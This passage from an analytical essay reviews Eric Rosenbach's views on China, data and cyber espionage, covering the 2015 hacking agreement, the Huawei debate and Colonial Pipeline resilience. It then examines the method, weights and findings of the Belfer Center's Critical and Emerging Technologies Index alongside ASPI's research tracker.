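The essay's proposed motive is that Chinese banks and insurers had less complete records than American ones and could have used the Equifax files to fill the gap. But a model that predicts which Americans will miss a loan payment may not work well on Chinese borrowers. Espionage is a simpler explanation and fits all four thefts. An intelligence service could match clearance files with hotel stays, medical claims and debts to find an official who travels often, has a sick child and needs money.

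Rosenbach also said that China "undeniably" had an advantage in data collection. This was a common view. *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019), published on Schneier on Security, called it the conventional story, though War on the Rocks cautioned that it was hard to say which country was ahead. An advantage in data collection now looks less important than it did, because developers trained large language models largely on text from the public internet, and advanced chips and skilled researchers became major bottlenecks. Rosenbach was right to worry about talent and to say that data was not all that mattered, but he was wrong to play down the need for exceptional programmers.

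### The 2015 confrontation

Rosenbach said he had negotiated with the Chinese over hacking while at the Pentagon. He called the Obama administration's early response slow and weak, but said that by 2015 it had turned to "explicit attribution, sanctions and improved cyber defenses." Chinese attacks then fell briefly, he said.

The sequence of events only partly supports him. In May 2014 the United States indicted five PLA officers for stealing from American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and that summer officials signaled that they might use it against Chinese companies. In September Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The United States had not yet imposed the sanctions, so any effect they had came from the threat.

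The security company FireEye later found that intrusions by Chinese groups had begun falling in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American pressure was likely one of several causes. The indictment might have helped start the decline, but the sanctions threat came too late to do so. Xi was also reorganizing the military and prosecuting corruption, which probably discouraged officers from hacking for private profit.

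The improvement did not last. Sacks told the subcommittee that China had broken the agreement, and Rosenbach said Chinese hacking had returned about 18 months before the hearing. The Equifax theft came slightly earlier, less than two years after the two presidents reached the agreement. If the threat of sanctions did change Beijing's behavior, Washington would have had to keep the threat credible for much longer to make the improvement last.

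### Where Sacks disagreed

Sacks accepted that China was stealing technology and described its use of surveillance against Muslims in Xinjiang. She and Rosenbach both wanted the United States to welcome foreign talent, and they disagreed mainly about how much to restrict. She argued for choosing a few vital technologies and protecting them aggressively. She called this a "small yard, high fence," a phrase she credited to former Defense Secretary Robert Gates. American chipmakers earned large profits in China and spent much of that money on research, so a broad break with China could weaken the companies it was meant to protect.

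Sacks wanted trade negotiators to press Beijing to let more commercial data leave China. She supported security reviews of foreign investors who would gain access to Americans' sensitive data, but wanted those reviews kept narrow because Beijing was using broad American reviews to justify its own data localization rules. Rosenbach considered Beijing's rules protectionist and was more willing than Sacks to respond with similar measures. But he never proposed that the United States adopt data localization, so they disagreed less than their tone suggested. Kallmer added that open data flows also help security, because companies need to move data across borders quickly to detect attacks and fix flaws.

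Their clearest disagreement was over Huawei. Rosenbach said he would never allow its equipment in the core of the American 5G network. Sacks thought a blanket ban was not the most effective answer. She wanted to manage three risks separately: backdoors in the equipment, bad engineering, and what Beijing might force the company to do in a war.

Rosenbach had the better argument. He said inspectors might find nothing wrong with Huawei's code one day, but the company could change it with a software update the next. The wartime risk Sacks described also supports Rosenbach's position, because no inspection can reveal what a government will order a company to do years later. However, Rosenbach overstated his evidence when he said Britain was already "ripping it all out." One British operator was removing Huawei equipment from the core of its mobile network, but the government did not order the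 company's equipment out of 5G networks until July 2020.

Sacks better anticipated which technologies would matter. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, she suggested tighter controls on some chipmaking equipment, such as the photolithography machines that print circuits, because China still depended on foreign suppliers. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

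Rosen wanted any restrictions to be reversible, in case China returned to market reforms. He warned that companies often present protectionism as national security. Ties in biotechnology complicate any plan for separation. He noted that China's industry grew out of access to America's, and that America's relied on tens of thousands of Chinese researchers.

### What became law

The federal government adopted the restrictions more readily than the rest of the program. In 2018, before Rosenbach testified, Congress expanded reviews of foreign investment, and the rules covering companies with sensitive personal data took effect in February 2020. A law enacted in March 2020 barred the use of certain federal subsidies to buy equipment from suppliers that threaten national security, and the government applied the ban to Huawei. In 2024 Congress prohibited data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive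 data to China and other adversaries.

The national privacy law fared worse, with comprehensive bills stalling in 2022 and again in 2024. The main antitrust bill aimed at large technology platforms also stalled. Visa policy moved in the opposite direction when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications in September 2025. In February 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI, Encryption, and Data Flows* still called for action on encryption and data flows. Cory and Sinha say the administration's China strategy lacks a global data policy.

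At the hearing, Sacks surprised the senators by saying that China was ahead of the United States on privacy legislation. China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in 2021. Pottinger and Feith saw the country's new data laws as a way to block outside access to Chinese data while the Communist Party kept collecting everyone else's. A privacy law can restrain companies without restraining the government, but Rosenbach's argument that privacy strengthens democracies depends on a law that restrains both.

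### Embedded endurance

Rosenbach wrote his next book, *Confronting Cyber Risk* (Falco and Rosenbach, 2021), for executives. His coauthor, Gregory Falco, was a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The book advises organizations to treat cyber threats as inevitable and prepare for them over the long term, using a ten-step approach called "embedded endurance." The approach addresses interrupted operations, a ruined reputation and lawsuits, which can all occur together.

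Digital assets depend on one another, so a company cannot protect them one at a time. According to the publisher's summary of *Confronting Cyber Risk*, leaders should plan prevention and resilience for each asset, whether people, networks, systems or data, and then consider how its failure would affect the whole organization.

One of the book's cases is Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals locked its business computers with ransomware, software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. The company shut the pipeline for several days, drivers lined up for gasoline, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Customers later sued. For a company like Colonial, embedded endurance might work like this:

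1. Managers list the assets the business needs and trace how they depend on one another. Colonial's pipeline stopped even though the ransomware had hit its business network, not the pipeline's controls.
2. They close the easiest ways in. The criminals had used an old remote-access account that needed only a password.
3. They assume someone will get in anyway, so they keep isolated backups and practice moving fuel and billing customers without the main network.
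4. They decide beforehand who will speak to customers and regulators, and which records the lawyers will need.
5. They rehearse the plan and revise it after every incident, because attackers change their methods too.

Following this advice lowers the left side of the deterrence inequality, *pB* < *qC*, because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay a ransom. The company can do little to raise the right side, since American law generally forbids it to hack back. Rosenbach had said in 2015 that criminals were among the hardest attackers to deter, so endurance makes the most sense against them, where his deterrence policy was weakest.

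It works less well against theft. Colonial could restart its pipeline, but Equifax could not undo the PLA's theft of 150 million people's personal details. Encrypting data and collecting less of it help only if companies do so before a break-in.

The Colonial case also undercuts part of Rosenbach's 2019 argument to the Senate that worry about an unlikely catastrophic attack on infrastructure was distracting leaders from protecting information. Two years later, ordinary criminals disrupted the fuel supply of several states. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese government hackers had gained access to critical infrastructure networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. Protecting data deserved more attention than it was getting, but not at the expense of protecting infrastructure.

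When Senator Ed Markey raised Chinese hacking of universities that did naval research, Rosenbach said it was unfair to expect a university to spend enough to keep out China's military. He suggested that the government or a defense contractor provide the security instead.

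## The program's work on technology power and military AI since 2023

In 2019, Rosenbach told senators that China was ahead in collecting data. In 2025, he and nine coauthors tried to measure such advantages in the Critical and Emerging Technologies Index (CET Index), which ranks 25 countries on AI and four other technologies. The index came out of DETS, which was running by February 2024, eight months after Rosenbach stepped down as the Belfer Center's co-director.

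### The program

The Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy* describes three areas of work. The first is defense policy, from the future of European security to plans for defending Taiwan. The second is new technology, including AI, autonomous systems, space, digital currencies and synthetic biology. The third is carrying out strategy, because governments often implement sound plans badly. Rosenbach had seen this problem at the Pentagon. In 2015, Cyber Command had a new strategy but no robust network for running a military campaign.

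DETS also trains future officials, and much of its research is part of that training. The Index team included Eleanor Crane, a quantum computing researcher at King's College London, two research assistants, and several recent master's graduates. Students wrote some of the accompanying country reports, which the Belfer Center published as *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025). In the Italian report, Carlo Giannone proposed an agency for high-risk technology modeled partly on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Rosenbach teaches graduate courses on emerging technology and on carrying out strategy, and online courses on cyber risk management and public-sector strategy.

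Senior officials who have come to speak with the students include Jen Easterly, then head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA; General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force; and Mircea Geoană, then NATO's deputy secretary general. Such visits show that Rosenbach still has good access to government, but they provide little evidence about whether the program changes policy.

Rosenbach's Belfer Center page lists him as a current member of the State Department's International Security Advisory Board and the Pentagon's Defense Business Board, while his Harvard Kennedy School page lists both as past positions.

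### How the Index works

Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, scored countries on AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. They also scored Europe as a bloc of seven countries, including Britain and Turkey. They divided each sector into pillars, such as computing power or human capital, and collected more than 3,375 data points, mostly from 2023. They count 48 pillars, although their tables list 44. Where a country published no figure, they estimated one from variables such as its population and GDP. These estimates are likely to understate small or poor countries that do better than those variables predict.

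The raw figures come in different units, so the authors put each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

They illustrate this by scoring an invented country's human capital in biotechnology. The country averages 150 high-quality publications per field, against 2,374.1 for the leader, which gives it a score of 0.063. Its top companies employ 10,000 people, against 814,408 for the leader, which gives it a score of 0.012. The average of the two scores is 0.038. No country leads on both measures, so the highest average is 0.93, and they rescale the averages again so that the top country scores 1. The invented country's final score is 0.041.

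A country's score in each sector is the weighted sum of its pillar scores, multiplied by 100. In AI, money and human capital each count for 20 percent. Algorithms, computing power and data each count for 15 percent, the accuracy of the country's top models counts for 10 percent, and regulation and international leadership each count for 2.5 percent.

This method can partly undo the weights for lower-ranked countries. When one country is far ahead on investment, nearly all the others score close to zero on it, but many countries can earn points by joining an international initiative. In another of the authors' invented examples, a country earns 6.10 points in AI, and 1.35 of them, more than a fifth, come from the international leadership pillar, which has 2.5 percent of the weight.

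### Choosing the weights

The overall score is a weighted sum of the five sector scores. To set the weights, Rosenbach and his coauthors rated each sector from 1 to 5 on six criteria: geopolitical significance (30 percent of the rating), effect on other technologies (25 percent), contribution to GDP (15 percent), and usefulness for both military and civilian purposes, supply-chain risk, and closeness to maturity (10 percent each). They then converted the ratings into shares and rounded them.

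| Sector | Rating | Share of all ratings | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 5.00 | 33.0% | 35% |
| AI | 3.65 | 24.1% | 25% |
| Biotechnology | 3.20 | 21.1% | 20% |
| Space | 2.30 | 15.2% | 15% |
| Quantum | 1.00 | 6.6% | 5% |

The calculation is transparent, but it relies on ratings that are matters of judgment. Semiconductors got a 5 on every criterion. AI got a 4 for geopolitical significance and a 2 for maturity. The maturity rating already looked low in 2025 and looks wrong now. If AI had also received a 5 on every criterion, each sector would have about 30 percent of the weight.

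Rosenbach and colleagues call the weights provisional, and their online dashboard lets users change them. Another of their invented countries shows what a change does. It scores 3.75 in AI, 5.00 in biotechnology, 8.20 in semiconductors, 4.50 in space and 3.70 in quantum, for a total of 5.67. Moving ten points of weight from semiconductors to AI changes the total by

0.10 × (3.75 − 8.20) = −0.445,

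so the country falls to about 5.22, a loss of 8 percent. A real country that depends on its chip industry would lose in the same way, and one that is stronger in AI than in chips would gain.

Changing the sector weights cannot move the United States out of first place, because it leads all five sectors. The weights do affect the size of its lead and the order of the countries below it. Which country ranks first could change only with different choices within the sectors, where the authors decided what to count and how much weight to give each pillar.

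### What the team found

The American lead is largest in space and AI and smallest in biotechnology. The authors say Europe's combined score is about half of America's and two-thirds of China's, which implies that China's is roughly three-quarters of America's. Japan and South Korea are the next highest-scoring countries, well behind both.

The biotechnology result depends heavily on how the sector is scored. The authors acknowledge that small changes to its pillar weights can put China ahead. They attribute China's strength there partly to pharmaceutical production and state-backed manufacturing, but their production pillar counts patents rather than medicines or factories. A better measure of manufacturing might raise or lower China's score, and either change could matter because the gap is so narrow.

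No country controls the whole semiconductor supply chain. The United States is strong in chip design and manufacturing equipment, and Taiwan is strong in advanced fabrication. China has the most fabrication capacity, but much of its experience is in less advanced chips and it depends on foreign equipment. The Index team found some support for Samm Sacks's 2019 warning that a break with China could hurt American chip companies. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools, estimated that one round of export controls cost it about $400 million, or 1.5 percent of annual revenue. Nvidia, the AI chip designer, expected to lose $5.5 billion from another restriction, but booming demand elsewhere more than made up for its lost Chinese sales. The team suggests an American "tech fund" to share risk with companies and help them depend less on China.

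They also think chip controls will fall short unless governments deal with cloud computing, which lets companies rent processing power without owning the chips. They want better intelligence on who uses these services and substantial penalties for violations.

Their sharpest advice was for Washington. They warned that the country could lose talent if research funding was cut, and urged the administration to reverse its "volatile actions on trade" and end its clashes with universities. Harvard, their employer, had a direct interest in that advice because it was suing the administration over frozen research money at the time. The argument is still reasonable, since they trace much of the American lead to universities and the people who work in them.

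### The data argument revisited

In AI, the United States leads on money, computing power and algorithms, while China leads on data and human capital. At first sight, this supports half of what Rosenbach said in 2019, because China has more data but has not taken the overall lead.

But the data pillar is a poor test. It combines the number of internet users with broadband subscriptions per person, which gives a country of 1.4 billion people a large advantage. Neither figure measures how much useful text, code or scientific data a developer can obtain. In *US, China and Europe*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Rosenbach and Giannone still call the value of data "often underestimated." They add that the United States compensates for China's volume with industrial and military data of the highest quality. This position is more careful than Rosenbach's in 2019 because it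 treats quality as a possible substitute for quantity.

The weights also show a change of mind, or at least of emphasis. Rosenbach had ranked data above programming talent, but the Index gives human capital more weight than data, and money, computing power and algorithms together make up half the AI score. The weights are assumptions and don't prove that data matters less, but they no longer reflect the view that data decides the contest.

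Events since then suggest the same. As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. If the volume of data were decisive, China should have done better. But export controls have also held Chinese developers back, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

The human capital pillar has a similar problem. The authors measured AI talent by counting publications, which puts the United States behind both China and Europe even though American companies build the leading models. They concede that publications are an imperfect proxy and that more of the breakthroughs now come from startups and corporate labs. Their measure of computing power is also weak, because it counts each country's machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers and misses much of the computing that companies use for AI.

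The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* is also out of date. It places France and China far behind the United States on the accuracy of their top models, which may have been fair for 2023 but badly understates China now. The index does say that two Chinese models released in 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, showed the American lead to be more vulnerable than people had assumed. Those models came too late for the 2023 data, so this warning rests on the authors' reading of the news and not on their scores. In March 2026, the online version was still the June 2025 edition.

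Some gaps affect particular countries. Singapore accounts for about a tenth of world semiconductor exports by value but gets no credit for chip fabrication, because the main source grouped it with "Other" countries. According to the student report on South Korea, the Index may miss that country's recent military spending on space and overlook differences between launch programs. Oddly, a country scores higher in AI for passing more AI laws, although the authors argue that Europe's rules are holding it back. The regulation pillar has too little weight to affect the scores much.

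### The Australian tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025) reported that China ranked first in 66 of the 74 technologies ASPI tracks and the United States in the other eight. Between 2003 and 2007, the United States led China in 60 of 64 technologies, according to MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race*. A March 2026 article on ASPI's own commentary site, *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (The Strategist, 2026), described China as moving toward a monopoly position in research on most of the tracked technologies.

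ASPI ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10 percent of research papers, here from 2020 to 2024, and treats that share as an early sign of future capability. The ranking is not meant to measure overall strength, as The Strategist explains. The CET Index also counts investment, factories, market shares, satellites and finished AI models, where the United States has built up advantages over decades.

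The two rankings also share some data. Rosenbach's team used ASPI's publication figures in all five sectors, and those figures help explain China's high scores for AI talent and quantum sensing. A reader could therefore accept both rankings and conclude that China produces more of the influential research, while the United States is still better at turning research into products and military power.

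Whether that will last depends on how reliably papers turn into capability. A country can publish excellent chip research and still lack the machines to manufacture its designs. Leading AI companies keep much of their best work private, so citations probably understate American strength. The Index team already finds China close behind in biotechnology and well ahead in quantum sensing, so a research lead seems more likely to become a practical one in those fields. ASPI's tracker is better for judging where China may catch up, while the CET Index is better for judging who could withstand a cutoff of chips or investment today.

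### Military AI and Taiwan

DETS treats AI and autonomous systems as central to future security. When Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited, he and the students discussed liquid neural networks, which adapt as their inputs change; AI agents, which can carry out tasks and interact with other models; and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to one student, Grady stressed that both people and technology had to be prepared.

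Rosenbach and Giannone go further, describing AI as a source of geopolitical power "on par with nuclear deterrence." The comparison is defensible as a statement of AI's importance but misleading about how AI works. A nuclear arsenal deters because an adversary can roughly foresee the consequences of attacking. AI is harder to observe, and much of its military value comes from improving things that armed forces already do, such as finding targets or planning supplies. Rosenbach and Giannone's own conclusion fits these differences better. They expect the winner to be the country that best integrates AI into its government and economy, and a nuclear arsenal never required that kind of integration.

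The Index cannot show which military uses AI best. Its biotechnology, space and quantum sectors each have a security pillar, but AI has none. The Index rates AI 4 out of 5 for its combined military and civilian usefulness, but that rating affects only the weight given to the whole sector. Two countries with equally good commercial models would score the same even if one country's army used them every day and the other's hardly used them.

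The space scores have a related problem. Rosenbach's coauthors gave credit for anti-satellite weapons, lasers, jamming and military satellites. They also warn that American forces and businesses rely so heavily on satellites that Chinese and Russian weapons offset part of the American lead. This is Rosenbach's 2015 "glass house" argument applied to space. The scores don't reflect this vulnerability because the coauthors chose only measures on which more is better. Each additional American satellite raises the score, even if it also gives an adversary another valuable target.

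The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes 70 to 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Rosenbach and Giannone call Taiwan the most sensitive point in the industry. TSMC has also built a factory in Arizona, which raises the question of who owns the technological power it provides. The United States looks less dependent on Taiwan if the factory counts as American, but if it counts as Taiwanese, Taiwan's power extends well beyond the island.

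The Index team saw merit in both answers. During a war, location matters most, because a president could secure the output of a factory in Arizona even if China had cut off Taiwan. Over a longer period, the knowledge needed to build the next generation of chips may matter more, and TSMC keeps most of its cutting-edge plants in Taiwan. It also limits how many parts of the process any one engineer learns, and since February 2025 Taiwan's government has had to approve the company's overseas joint ventures. The Index counts some parts of the chip supply chain by location and others by company headquarters, so its semiconductor scores do not consistently measure how much capacity the United States would have left if it lost access to Taiwan.
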